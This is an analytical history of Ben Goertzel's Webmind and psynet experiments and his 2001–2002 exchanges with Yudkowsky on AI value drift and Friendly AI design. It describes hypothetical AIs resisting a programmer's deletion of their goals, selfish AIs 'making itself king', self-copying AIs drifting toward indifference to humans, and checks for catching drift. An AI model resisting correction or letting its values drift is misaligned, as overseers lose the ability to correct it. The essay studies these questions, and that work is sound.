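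The formula doesn't support that inference. Suppose each candidate is a single bit, where 0 has fitness 1 and 1 has fitness 4. A single bit has no parts to swap, but the formula still applies, with a constant of 1, and gives 4/m². Differences between populations grow almost fourfold when nearly every candidate is a 0, and shrink to about a quarter when nearly every candidate is a 1. Selection alone causes this narrowing, and mutation-only algorithms also use selection. Goertzel adds that crossover works better in practice, which is separate evidence.

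Goertzel also used a genetic algorithm to look for strange attractors. Another researcher, Sprott, had searched for them by choosing the coefficients of a pair of quadratic equations at random. About 85% of these choices made the values diverge to infinity, and nearly all the rest led to a fixed point or a repeating cycle. Goertzel instead bred new sets of coefficients from old ones, by swapping entries and making small random changes. Depending on the details, his method found strange attractors about 5 to 50 times as efficiently as random search. He wanted a varied collection, so he counted it as a failure if the population converged on a single answer.

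This is decent evidence that simulated evolution can find forms nobody has seen before. But the programmer supplied the test for chaos, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a system will develop a structure without being asked to.

### Evolution on a grid

The Simple Evolving Ecology, or SEE, was closer to the psynet model. Goertzel was programming it with his colleague Matthew Iklé when he wrote the 1997 book. He hoped it could serve as a minimal model of a mind because it combined evolution with the influence of neighbors on one another.

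SEE consists of a network of cells, such as the squares of a grid, each with its own population of agents. In the early experiments the agents were strings of bits. The fitter strings in each cell reproduce with crossover and mutation, and some strings migrate to neighboring cells. A string's fitness is a weighted average of how well it suits its cell's environment and how well it fits in with the other strings nearby. With equal weights, a string that scores 10 for environment and 2 for fitting in has a fitness of 6, so it loses to a string that scores 7 for both.

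Most early runs set the second kind of fitness to zero, so they tested an ordinary genetic algorithm spread over a grid. The populations settled into fixed states, and a tiny change at the start could move much of the population to a different cell. When Goertzel switched the second kind of fitness on, some runs still settled while others became completely chaotic. He expected the interesting behavior to lie between these extremes.

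Most strikingly, neighboring cells came to hold similar strings. Goertzel saw this as a primitive version of the web of association. His explanation was that a migrant is likely to die among very different strings, so neighboring populations do better if they resemble each other.

Mixing could produce the same result without any such advantage. If two cells exchange a tenth of their strings in every round, the difference between them falls by a fifth each time. After ten rounds only about a tenth of it remains, even without selection. A run with migration but no selection would have helped separate the two explanations, but Goertzel doesn't report one.

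He had also hoped that a hierarchy would form, with small blocks of cells nested in larger ones, each with its own attractors. The hierarchy didn't form by itself, but it did when he set the migration rates so that the grid was already divided into clusters within clusters, and it then preserved itself.

Goertzel stressed that these results were preliminary. The hierarchy did not appear unprompted, which is weak evidence against his hypothesis that a system is likely to reach a dual network from an arbitrary start. The hierarchy's persistence fits his hypothesis that a dual network maintains itself, but it would be stronger evidence if the hierarchy had survived after Goertzel made the migration rates equal again.

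### The primordial soup

Goertzel's most direct test of self-organization started with a "primordial soup" of transformations. Some turned other transformations into numbers, and the rest turned them into new transformations. He planned to give the soup plenty of data, let it mutate, and give it more computing resources when it succeeded at practical tasks. In a company paper on Webmind, Goertzel writes that an attempt in 1994 "failed miserably". A collaborator tried a different version in 1997, which also failed.

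In his memoir, Goertzel describes what was probably the same 1994 program. He wrote it in Haskell, a programming language he found beautiful but "fantastically inefficient", and it did little except make the computer run out of memory.

He thought the problem was that the soup had to carry out, all at once, three processes that are separate in biology. Evolution produces a species' genes over millions of years. Growth then turns those genes into a brain that already has a good deal of structure, and learning adapts that brain during a single lifetime. He concluded that programmers must build in more of the structure they want, just as a newborn child already has some of the structure of a mind.

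The diagnosis is plausible, but the failures don't establish it, because a program that runs out of memory may have stopped long before any structure could form. Goertzel continued to believe that a soup with enough resources would eventually become intelligent, and no failure on a real computer could refute that. The 1994 attempt does show that the approach was hopeless on the computers he had.

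He already had similar doubts about the self, which he thought might need a society to form. In *From Complexity to Creativity* he doubted that artificial agents would discover the value of cooperation unless someone wired them for it. So he proposed "explicit socialization", in which each agent knows from the start that the others exist and uses a separate model to predict each one. An agent with ten neighbors would need eleven models, one for each neighbor and one for the environment. If it also modeled how each neighbor modeled the world, it would need another 110.

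Goertzel called this approach somewhat disappointing philosophically, and in 1997 he hadn't yet implemented it. Webmind's designers later did something similar by providing special nodes to represent the system itself, its users and other Webminds.

### Nodes, links and wanderers

In the unpublished manuscript *Webmind's Digital Environment*, Ben Goertzel and his father describe walking a "fine line" between programming a mind and letting it evolve and learn. They wanted to program only as much as they had to, but that turned out to be more and more as the project went on. The first version had only a small set of agent types. During 1999 the company began "wiring" in specialized agents for particular kinds of thinking, so by 2001 the design had about 100 types of node, along with a dozen types of link.

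A node stands for something fairly stable, such as a news article, a series of share prices, a word or a concept. A link records a relationship between nodes. A similarity link might join "dog" and "wolf", while an inheritance link runs from a narrower category to a broader one, such as from "dog" to "mammal". Wanderers are agents that a node sends out to find related nodes and build links to them. They move partly at random, but they favor regions of the network that have already proved relevant.

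In the theory, all the magicians act at once. Webmind usually ran on computers with four processors each and could contain millions of nodes, so the nodes had to take turns. The activation that reached a node along its links helped determine how soon its next turn came.

Other routines created new nodes by merging or splitting old ones, or by combining links into logical formulas. Webmind also used genetic algorithms to evolve some of its agents. Each evolving object had to contain a procedure for calculating its own fitness, so natural selection there used a standard that a programmer had written.

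Some of the reasoning rules came from NARS, which Pei Wang had designed for a mind that never has enough knowledge or time. Such rules derive new links from old ones. In deduction, if robins are birds and birds are animals, then robins are animals. In induction, if robins are birds and robins sing, then perhaps birds in general sing. In abduction, if robins fly and birds fly, then perhaps robins are birds. Induction and abduction can easily lead to false conclusions, so links could carry a measure of uncertainty.

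Reasoning was supposed to extend what Webmind learned from its own data to things it had never encountered. Goertzel's example is the word "big". Webmind could learn what a big change in prices meant, and then use that knowledge to interpret a phrase about a big upheaval in the Japanese government.

### Following a query through the system

Suppose a user asked Webmind which markets were suffering from trouble at Asian banks. The program would have dealt with the question in four steps:

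1. It parses the sentence, using categories of words it already has, and turns it into nodes and links in short-term memory.
2. It creates a node for the query, which sends out wanderers to build links to related nodes.
3. Activation spreads from the query node through the network.
4. After a certain time, the program collects the nodes that this query has made most active and returns them as the answer.

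In an example with invented numbers, the query node passes 6 units of activation each to "Asia" and "bank". "Asia" passes 3 units to an article about Korean banks and 3 to one about holidays in Thailand. "Bank" passes 3 to the same Korean article and 3 to one about American mortgages. The Korean article ends up with 6 units and the others with 3 each, so it comes first.

An ordinary search engine could find that article by matching words. Webmind might also find an article that mentioned only "lenders", if its wanderers had already linked that word to "bank". The program kept revising its links, so the same question could get a different answer a week later. To predict the answer, a programmer would have needed to know the state of the whole network as well as all the rules.

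But none of these steps requires an emergent mind. Spreading activation along sensible links can produce useful answers even in a network with no self-producing groups and no self.

### What the programmers coded

In the company paper, Goertzel says that the structures the psynet model treats as most essential to intelligence "are coded into" Webmind, but flexibly enough that each can adapt to the others. The principles divide roughly as follows.

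| Principle | What the programmers supplied | What had to form by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Magicians act on one another | Types of node, link and wanderer | The particular nodes and links |
| Attention follows meaning | The rule for spreading activation | Where attention went |
| The mind has a web and a hierarchy | Similarity links, inheritance links and category nodes | The particular categories |
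| The web and hierarchy match | Routines that infer category links from similarity links | How closely they matched |
| The mind forgets what is least useful | Importance values and deletion routines | Which items survived |
| The mind reasons | Rules of inference | The conclusions |
| The mind has a self | A node for the self | The system's picture of itself |
| Groups of magicians produce themselves | No specific routine | The groups |

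Finding a dual network in Webmind would have been poor evidence that dual networks emerge. Goertzel described the match between web and hierarchy as automatic in Webmind, because the program inferred one from the other and then added similarity links between the categories.

Self-producing groups would have been a better test of the theory. Goertzel proposed testing for them by deleting the node for an abstract category and seeing whether the system regenerated something similar. He expected that it would, but gave no result. A success would have been hard to interpret, because Webmind's routine for forming categories could have replaced a deleted "mammal" node just by grouping dogs, cats and horses by similarity again. An ordinary clustering program would pass the same test.

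Language was a clearer case of something the team had hoped the system would learn by itself. Goertzel recalls that they first tried to teach Webmind language by having it extract patterns from texts, but this "didn't work very well". They turned to databases of rules written by linguists, though they still wanted the system to adapt those rules as it learned. Large language models have since learned grammar from text, using far more data and computing power, so the failure probably reflects Webmind's methods and hardware more than any limit on what can emerge from text.

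### Goals and control

In 1999 Webmind's main goal was to give meaningful answers to questions from "important entities (human and computer)", both then and in the future. By 2001 its starting goals were user happiness, safe memory use and the creation of new information.

In the 2001 design, as Goertzel explains it, each of these goals, whether supplied or derived, was a node. The program would pick an important goal and run small programs, called schemas, that seemed likely to achieve it in the current situation. It would then give credit to schemas that had helped with important goals. If no existing schema was good enough, it would try to make a better one by combining and mutating old ones.

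The team planned to teach a "baby" Webmind whose top goal was its own happiness, which was also a node. Happiness would rise when the people talking to the system were happy, when the system discovered something interesting and when a user clicked a reward button. The team also planned a punishment button. They expected to redefine happiness by hand as the system matured, much as evolution has made different things please children and adults.

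On paper, this gave the programmers a good deal of control. They chose the starting goals, the parameters and the types of node, and they defined happiness and could change the definition. But they had less control over the goals that the program derived. In his overview, Goertzel doesn't mention any rule to stop a derived goal from becoming more important than the goal it was meant to serve. The programmers would also have given up their most direct control if he had automated the redefinition of happiness, as he hoped to do once people and other Webminds were teaching many copies of the system.

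Inspecting the system would have been of limited help. The interface was supposed to display the importance of some of the system's feelings, but Goertzel warned that the feelings themselves were spread across the network. Some of Webmind's concepts were also hard to put into words. One concept that helped it predict markets was related to European unification, but Goertzel said it was a particular slant on the subject that the program had picked up from the news.

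The company also learned a small practical lesson about choosing the wrong objective. In early 1999 it tried to find the best posts on financial message boards by selecting the ones that most helped its software predict the market. If a hundred people wrote that Microsoft was terrible, that might well help to predict the share price, but nobody wanted to read all hundred messages. The software had selected posts that met its objective but were useless to readers. In this case the problem was obvious at once, because people could see the messages.

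The company closed before the team got the baby Webmind's learning to work, so the team never found out how well the goal system worked. When Goertzel argued in 2001 about how an AI's values would change, he could draw an analogy with genetic algorithms, but he had no record of how Webmind's goals changed.

### The state of the software in 2001

Goertzel writes in his memoir that version 0.5, which the team finished at the start of 2001, was the first to include all the modules, and that they worked together across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. But in the April overview, he says the system was too inefficient for the team to test all the processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. Both statements can be true if the modules ran together but did little demanding work. The second matters more for the theory, because the intelligence was supposed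 to come from combining the processes.

Version 0.5 had hundreds of parameters that affected one another in complicated ways. Finding good values required many experiments, and each one took too long. The programmers were also still fixing bugs, so when a run went badly they couldn't easily tell whether a parameter or a bug was the cause. Goertzel was encouraged mainly by finding that values that worked well for a module on its own were usually at least acceptable when it ran with the others.

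One engineer had just rewritten the most important thought processes in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. The existing system had over 750,000 lines of Java, most of which handled supporting jobs such as communication between machines. Goertzel expected this and other changes to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. Even at that speed, learning new schemas would have taken so much computing power that he planned to spread the work over thousands or even millions of computers on the Internet.

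Self-modification was a goal for version 2.0, so nobody had observed Webmind improving itself. The builders' beliefs about a self-improving Webmind were based on theory.

The company's products don't help much in judging the theory either. The Classification System, which sorted documents into categories, combined parts of the AI Engine's code with other software. Goertzel says it was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for competing products. Even if he is right, that accuracy doesn't show that the system had a mind, because software can sort documents well without one.

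### The market tests

The company's strongest reported results came from predicting financial markets. Goertzel's company paper compares predictions from numerical data alone with predictions that also used the news. The profits it reports come from simulated trading over a year.

| Market | Correct direction without text | Correct direction with text | Profit without text | Profit with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
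| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

To produce these predictions, the program looked for concepts whose prominence in one day's news helped predict the market's next move. For 1996 and 1997, one of the most useful was trouble at Asian banks, which tended to come before falls in the Dow. A genetic algorithm then looked for the best trading rules for each market, combining the news with numerical indicators.

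Correctly predicting the Dow's daily direction 90% of the time would be extraordinary, and there are good reasons to doubt the figure. It comes from the company that was selling the software. The paper doesn't report how many predictions the program made or whether it was tested on data it hadn't already used to find its concepts and rules.

A search through enough rules will find some that fit the past by luck. If 1,000 worthless rules each predict the market's direction at random for 20 days, about 21 of them will be right on at least 15 days. Chance is less likely to produce that accuracy over a whole year, but a program that can generate both concepts and rules has far more than 1,000 candidates to choose from.

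Goertzel says that the prediction work continued successfully but was nearly impossible to sell, because the field was full of frauds and of clever people fooling themselves. The company eventually set up a small fund that used the technology. Investors' reluctance is only weak evidence against the software, since they would have had trouble recognizing a system that worked.

The figures, if accurate, suggest that news contains information about markets. A much simpler program might also exploit that information, so the figures don't support the psynet model in particular. In the financial work, Webmind's language and reasoning modules weren't running at full strength, and the program didn't use its self nodes or social nodes.

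A better test of emergence would have checked whether the whole system could do something that its modules couldn't do separately. In the company's commercial work, however, the team found after some experiments that it could build the Market Predictor as a simpler program, without what Goertzel called the "full emergent intelligence" of the AI Engine.

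## The 2001 argument that AIs would drift towards indifference

In January 2001, about two months before Webmind Inc. closed, Goertzel told Yudkowsky that AIs might well become indifferent to humans, even if programmers made the first ones friendly. He was predicting what people now usually call value drift, a gradual change in what an AI values as it learns or modifies itself. He based this prediction on his experience with genetic algorithms and a guess about what AIs would find interesting.

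### The selfish Webmind

On 1 October 2000, someone on the SL4 mailing list asked Goertzel whether runaway AI worried him. Goertzel replied that he wasn't very concerned about AIs turning evil through their own motives, and worried more about evil humans using them. He reasoned that AIs on the Internet wouldn't grow up among predators and prey, and would succeed by being useful to people. He said he didn't know what their psychology would be like once they stopped being mainly servants.

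He attached some speculations from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*. There he explains that a programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise whenever the actors it deals with seem happy. Compassionate Webminds would have a reason to give one another good answers and share resources. He reports that simulations supported his hunch that this would make the whole community more intelligent. But a single selfish Webmind could take advantage of the others and "make itself king". Others would then see that selfishness worked, and the compassionate society would dissolve.

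Goertzel ruled out a global authority to keep selfish Webminds off the Internet, because nobody owned the Internet. The only other remedy he could see was ostracism. Compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when dealing with them would bring short-term benefits. They would also have to recognize selfishness from the outside, while selfish Webminds learned to hide it. Compassionate Webminds would sometimes mistake a harmless eccentric for a selfish Webmind and shun it.

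This kind of compassion isn't specific to humans. A Webmind that came to deal mostly with other Webminds would care mostly about their happiness, even if nobody had edited its goals.

### The January letters

Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, a web page where he posted some of his correspondence, reproduces his side of the January exchange and quotes Yudkowsky's replies. According to Yudkowsky, the copy of his argument that Goertzel had at that point included the case against imagining AIs as human, but only a quick summary of how the goal system would work. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first version of the full text, for comment, on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*

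Goertzel found the arguments he had read convincing. AIs wouldn't have to hunt or fight for mates, and they could examine their own workings and remove traits they disliked. He expected them to be "vastly mentally healthier than humans". But an AI without aggression might still not care about people, and he guessed that indifference to humans could become "an inexorable attractor". He also expected some survival of the fittest among AIs, because computing resources are finite and AIs can copy themselves almost without limit. AIs with more initiative and motivation would be more likely to survive.

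In all his experiments with genetic algorithms, he wrote, initial conditions had been "fairly irrelevant", because populations ended up in large basins of attraction wherever they started. He argued that if friendliness to humans has a smaller basin than indifference, random variation will soon lead indifference to dominate.

Yudkowsky asked what forces would create this attractor. He supposed that Goertzel was imagining AIs that killed and devoured one another, so that any AI that put energy into being friendly would soon die out. Goertzel answered that he had nothing so violent in mind. He thought most AIs would find other AIs more interesting than humans, just as most humans find other humans more interesting than computers or animals. The AIs would want to succeed in their own social network, and humans would become largely irrelevant to them.

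Yudkowsky's other objection was that evolution requires imperfect replication. It wasn't clear to him that a Friendly AI would want to copy itself, and he asked why one that did would let the copies' friendliness change or let cutthroat competition develop. An AI that foresaw either result would have to treat copying itself as unfriendly, unless it found a way around the problem.

Goertzel replied that a mind could also expand to fill all the available processors, and would necessarily become something different in doing so. AIs could also compete without hostility. Some would serve rival companies. Others might share the goal of creating as much knowledge as possible but disagree about how to do it, so each would have good reason to want the same processors.

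Goertzel also answered the point about imperfect copying, arguing that AIs would do it deliberately as a way of learning. If an AI thought of a change that might make it smarter but couldn't predict the effects in detail, it would make a clone with the change and watch what happened, instead of risking its own mind. He pictured AIs pursuing their own goals by their own judgment, with friendliness to humans as perhaps "number 5,347 on their priority list".

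Yudkowsky suggested that programmers would have to control the selection themselves, by making sure that the first AIs able to copy themselves without human help were friendly enough to want to keep their offspring friendly too. Goertzel strongly suspected that those first AIs would be that friendly, but he doubted that their descendants would be 99 generations later.

### How well the premises hold up

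The premise about AIs' interest in one another is weak if it rests on the comparison with humans. People's interest in other people is at least partly an evolved trait, and Goertzel had just agreed that AIs needn't share traits that humans evolved. A better argument would be that AIs will deal mainly with other AIs because they have more to offer one another than humans can offer them. They would then feel the kind of compassion he described in October mainly for other AIs.

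His expectation that friendliness would lose weight relative to an AI's other goals is more plausible, and this could happen without the AI caring any less about people. Suppose an AI divides its effort in proportion to the weights of its goals, which total 100, and friendliness has a weight of 10. If the AI acquires new goals with a total weight of 900, friendliness keeps its weight of 10, but its share of the effort falls from 10% to 1%.

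In September 2000, Yudkowsky had himself raised a related problem on a mailing list. He argued that the best way to play chess hardly depends on whether the player's ultimate goal is friendly or hostile. An AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals while its top-level goal of friendliness stayed "crystalline and brittle", and later versions might come to favor the subgoals. Dan Fabulich replied that this was desirable, because he wanted the AI to be free to discover better goals than the ones it started with.

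An AI could run the clone experiment without changing its values, by altering only the clone's reasoning rules, testing the clone in isolation and deleting it afterwards. But in Webmind, goals were nodes in the same network as everything else, so a change in how the system reasoned could easily affect what it pursued. An AI that can't predict a change's effects in detail can't rule out effects on its goals.

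The lesson from genetic algorithms transfers least well. Yudkowsky's central point was that an AI could inspect a mutation and refuse it, which a candidate in a genetic algorithm can't do. The lesson applies even less to a single mind that expands to fill the available computers, since there is no population to evolve. Goertzel's own experiments didn't always support it either. In his Simple Evolving Ecology, a tiny change at the start could move much of the population to a different cell.

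The size of a basin also doesn't determine where a system will spend its time. A marble may stay in a narrow, deep hollow through shaking that would throw it out of a wide, shallow one. For AIs, what matters is how often they change from friendly to indifferent and from indifferent to friendly.

### A two-state illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on those two rates. Imagine many lines of descent, each starting with a friendly AI. In every generation, a friendly line has a probability of 0.02 of turning indifferent, and an indifferent line has a probability of 0.001 of turning friendly again. If f is the friendly share in one generation, the share in the next is

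0.98 × f + 0.001 × (1 − f).

The share falls from 100% to 98% after one generation and to about half after 35. After 99 generations it is about 16%, which agrees with Goertzel's forecast. In the long run it settles at 0.001/0.021, or about 5%.

In this model, the effect of the starting point fades slowly. After 99 generations, about 4% of lines are friendly if all started indifferent, compared with 16% if all started friendly. After 500 generations, both figures are about 5%.

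Now suppose that the AIs guard their goals, so that a friendly line turns indifferent with a probability of only 0.0001 in each generation. An indifferent AI would guard its goals too, so no indifferent line ever becomes friendly again. About 99% of the lines are still friendly after 99 generations.

Yudkowsky explained in February 2002 that such an AI would guard even bad goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had, and almost every change would look like a mistake. By then his fear was the opposite of Goertzel's. He feared that, without some extra mechanism, goals would be eternally stable even when they were "boring and stupid and wrong".

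Yudkowsky described an intermediate case in his 2008 essay *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that if researchers with shallow insight built a self-improving AI, it would first improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift. Later it would be smart enough to guarantee that its improvements preserved its values, which would then stay fixed forever. In the table, the lines for this case drift at the original rates for 20 generations and then stop changing.

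| Assumption | Friendly after 99 generations | Friendly in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Goals drift freely | 16% | 5% |
| Goals drift for 20 generations, then freeze | 67% | 67% |
| AIs guard their goals from the start | 99% | None, though half remain after about 6,900 generations |

Goertzel and Yudkowsky could both have accepted this arithmetic. They disagreed about whether the rates would be set by AIs that wanted to stay friendly or by a process that no AI controlled.

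The model leaves out selection, which could produce Goertzel's result even if no AI ever changed its goals. Suppose there are 99 friendly AIs for every indifferent one, and the indifferent ones leave 5% more copies in each generation. After 99 generations they outnumber the friendly ones by about 125 to 99. So besides guarding their own goals, the friendly AIs have to limit how fast the others multiply, which is roughly the job Goertzel had given to ostracism.

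### Screening out harmful changes

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work published that June, gave a much fuller answer. In an endorsement at the front, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Yudkowsky agreed with him that blind evolution would destroy friendliness. If a tournament copies and mutates AIs and keeps the best chess players, only traits that help them win will survive. The AIs might evolve an instinct to protect their pawns, but not one to protect their own memory, because nothing in the tournament threatens it. Friendliness would likewise disappear unless the tournament tested for it.

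But Yudkowsky thought a mature AI would have little use for blind mutation. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test each change to itself. It could test 100 random changes, or ten changes with 90 units of thought behind each, or a single change with 990 units of thought behind it. Unlike natural evolution, which can only make random changes, an AI can think about each change first, including whether it would damage the AI's goals.

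If copying and mutating whole AIs turned out to be the best route to greater intelligence, he proposed that friendly AIs screen every mutation twice. He thought a community of AIs that policed itself this way could "smash evolution flat". The first screen would use a tenth of their capacity and should be good enough to catch every harmful change by itself. The second would use all of their capacity. If it ever caught something the first had missed, the AIs should abandon the whole process as unsafe. He expected a thousand such warnings before any harmful change got past both screens.

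The figure of a thousand depends on the screens having different weaknesses. If both rely on the same mistaken idea of friendliness, a change that gets past the first because of that mistake will probably get past the second too, and there may be no warning.

Yudkowsky also suggested keeping versions of the original AI, with its original goals, to spot problems as they developed. This is a good way to catch gradual drift. Suppose the weight an AI gives to friendliness falls by 1% in each generation, and a check rejects any fall of more than 2%. If the check compares each AI only with its parent, every generation passes, even though 63% of the original weight has gone after 99 generations. If it compares each AI with the original instead, it rejects the third generation.

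These safeguards protect a community only if all its members want to run them. Yudkowsky knew that others might not, and he worried that projects based on evolution could get ten times as much funding and hardware as their rivals. His advice not to use evolution could guide a careful project, but it doesn't address Goertzel's point that AIs working for competing companies would compete because their owners did.

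*The Selfish Machine*, a more recent paper by philosophers, argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. It compares the development of AI to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility. The comparison is reassuring as long as people do the breeding, but Goertzel was worried about the 99th generation of AIs that copy themselves without human help, when the breeders would also be AIs.

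### The pace of growth

Goertzel's forecast assumes many AIs and many generations of them. This matches the picture of gradual growth within a human economy that Yudkowsky had reported in October 2000. If one AI instead became far more intelligent than everyone else within days, as Yudkowsky thought possible, it might never have competitors. The danger would then lie almost entirely in that AI's goals and how they changed as it became more intelligent.

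In April 2001 Goertzel wrote that he expected someone, most likely his own team, to build a fairly intelligent AI that people could teach. It would learn about programming, practice on simple programs and, after much experience, start to improve itself. The rise from there to superhuman intelligence would take years. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to use self-modification earlier, to reach the first fairly intelligent AI, but Goertzel hadn't found a good way to do that.

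*Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) was a June appeal for investors in a new company. In it, Goertzel added that program code would be a very poor first subject for a "baby" AI, because code is mostly processes, not data. He recommended molecular biology instead. An AI that started with genes and proteins would presumably need some time before it could rewrite itself.

A slow rise would give people time to notice drift. With the free-drift rates in the model, about 18% of lines become indifferent within ten generations, and anyone comparing them with the original would probably notice the change. But Goertzel didn't say how long a generation would last. If there were one a year, the 99th would arrive after about a century, and if there were one a day, it would arrive after just over three months.

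People still worry about populations of AIs. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge discussed the writer Scott Alexander's argument that AIs might end up in extreme Malthusian competition because they can copy themselves so quickly. In such competition, a population grows until its resources can barely support it. This scenario is closer to the one Yudkowsky at first attributed to Goertzel than to the one Goertzel had in mind.

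### Humanity's place

On 24 January 2001 a correspondent told Goertzel that, in predicting AIs would lose interest in humans, he was really talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel answered that this didn't follow, since the arrival of humans hadn't been the end of other primates. The comparison isn't very comforting, because human demand for land threatens many primate species with extinction, though hardly anyone wishes them harm. Goertzel also expected AIs to seek a lot of resources.

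In the same letter he wrote, "I don't see human-ness itself as a virtue." He most valued humanity's intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, which he believed were not tied to the human form and would continue in other forms of life. He wrote that AIs could make human life happier, but could also make it worse, or cause it to dwindle until something "generally accepted as 'better'" replaced it.

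Someone could accept Goertzel's forecast and regard it as a catastrophe, or share his values and expect AIs to stay friendly. But a person's values affect how much effort they think preventing drift is worth. Someone who cares mainly about intelligence and creativity has less reason to insist that the 99th generation of AIs still look after humans.

Goertzel himself cared what happened to people. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) criticizes a group of technological optimists who mostly wanted little or no government. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had told an interviewer that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel found this disturbing. He imagined future despots selling air by the cubic meter and excusing the deaths of those who couldn't pay by saying that humans were becoming obsolete anyway. He called for "a humanist transhumanism" and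 hoped that human compassion would outlive the human body in its present form.

In April 2001 he also expected humans to be part of the global brain and to be "swept up" with it into a superintelligence. AIs would then have less opportunity to become indifferent to people, because the two would no longer be separate. He didn't explain how this fitted with his January forecast.

Goertzel's hope that AIs would be compassionate is hard to reconcile with his claim that starting conditions hardly matter. If the claim is true, building compassion into the first AIs wouldn't make later ones compassionate. Compassion would have to be an attractor, a state that AIs tend towards from many different starting points. Goertzel suggested something like this when he called compassion essential to the evolution of cultures and societies. But by his own account, a compassionate society of Webminds would survive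 only if its members managed to shut out selfish ones, and the compassion that survived might be only for one another, not for humans.

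## The 2002 proposal to fit an AI's values to the structure of its mind

In early 2001 Goertzel predicted that AIs would become indifferent to people largely regardless of their initial values. A year later he was designing Novamente and had to decide which values to give it. He proposed that values would last longer if they suited the structure of the mind that held them. He developed this idea as an alternative to Yudkowsky's design, in which everything an AI does serves the single goal of being good to people.

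### Friendliness as the only final goal

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguishes supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts they will help achieve another goal. Someone might open a car door to get in, get in to drive to work, and work to earn money. If the job disappeared, they would have no reason to open the door.

Desirability passes backward along these predictions. If a goal is worth 10 units and an action has an 80% chance of achieving it, the action inherits 8 units. If the AI then learns that the chance is only 10%, the action's desirability drops to 1 unit, regardless of its earlier value.

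In a Friendly AI, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI values improving itself or answering a user's question only if it expects that to lead to Friendliness. Yudkowsky stresses that Friendliness doesn't overrule the other goals, because a plan that doesn't serve Friendliness never becomes desirable.

This was his answer to cases like the Goldbach example, where an AI harms people in order to finish a proof. He argued that the AI would not protect a subgoal for its own sake, because a single decision process judges every action by its predicted effect on the supergoal. This works only if the AI traces its plans back to the supergoal, which takes computing time. He suggested that the AI could form plans using quick rules of thumb and then run one full check before acting.

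Yudkowsky also warned programmers not to turn a subgoal into a supergoal for convenience. If they want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, they should give it their actual reason, that a more capable Friendly AI could do people more good later. The AI would then stop if that reason no longer held.

The same reasoning is supposed to protect Friendliness when the AI rewrites itself, since a Friendly AI would reject any change it expected to make it less friendly. Yudkowsky expected the sound parts of the design to survive because the AI would re-create them if they were missing. If someone deleted its sorting procedure, a capable AI would write another. But if a programmer had imposed a feature for a reason the AI didn't accept, the AI would eventually remove it.

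This resembles the self-producing groups of the psynet model, except that Yudkowsky's AI re-creates a part because it judges the part useful. The magicians in a psynet group re-create one another whether or not that helps the mind.

### Learning what Friendliness is

An AI that was certain of its supergoals would protect even the mistaken ones. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one as a mistake. The AI predicts that it will fulfill all three if it prevents the deletion but only two if it doesn't, so it prevents the deletion.

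Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its current supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, rather than as the definition of it. In one of his comic examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of them. An AI that regards this conclusion as correct by definition goes ahead, but one that regards it as a guess asks first, because a few seconds' delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

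What the programmers tell the AI then counts as evidence. In a worked example, the AI is 90% confident that some action is Friendly, so out of 100,000 imagined cases the action is Friendly in 90,000 and unfriendly in 10,000. The AI expects the programmers to call it unfriendly in 9,000 of the unfriendly cases, but in only 9 of the Friendly ones. If they do call it unfriendly, the probability that they are right is

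9,000 / (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%.

One remark from the programmers reverses a belief the AI holds confidently, because the AI thinks they hardly ever make that particular mistake. But it thinks this largely because they told it so. Yudkowsky acknowledged the circularity and answered that the AI could test how reliable the programmers were. He also conceded that if an AI somehow concluded that their statements were worthless, reassurance might never change its mind.

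Yudkowsky's later work gives a good reason to keep the goal open to correction. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the part of his theory that describes what Friendliness is. An AI that took the earlier description as final would have been stuck with it even after Yudkowsky replaced it.

### A node that stays the same while its meaning changes

Goertzel first considered how to build something like this in Novamente. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) sent the SL4 mailing list a draft passage from a book about the system on 8 March 2002. Novamente wasn't designed to have a hierarchy of goals, but he thought programmers could approximate one with a goal node called MaximizeFriendliness. They would feed the node activation constantly and encourage the system to link its other goals to it as subgoals.

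He doubted that this would keep the system friendly. If the AI made a small error while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that poorer judgment to evaluate its next change, so errors could build on one another. Its idea of Friendliness might also shift slowly without anything that counts as an error.

An obvious remedy is to give the AI a further goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing much. Goertzel thought this would be extremely hard because a concept's meaning depends on the concepts around it. Revising those could change what the Friendliness node meant without altering the node. For instance, the node might be linked to "help", and "help" to "what people ask for". If the AI later linked "help" to "what keeps people quiet", someone inspecting the Friendliness node would see no difference.

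As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the meaning of Friendliness depends on 100 links, and each revision replaces 3% of them at random. After ten revisions about 74 of the original links remain. After 30 revisions the number is

100 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40.

The old and new meanings then share 40 links out of 160 altogether. By Goertzel's symmetric measure of shared meaning, they overlap by only 25%, although no single revision changed very much.

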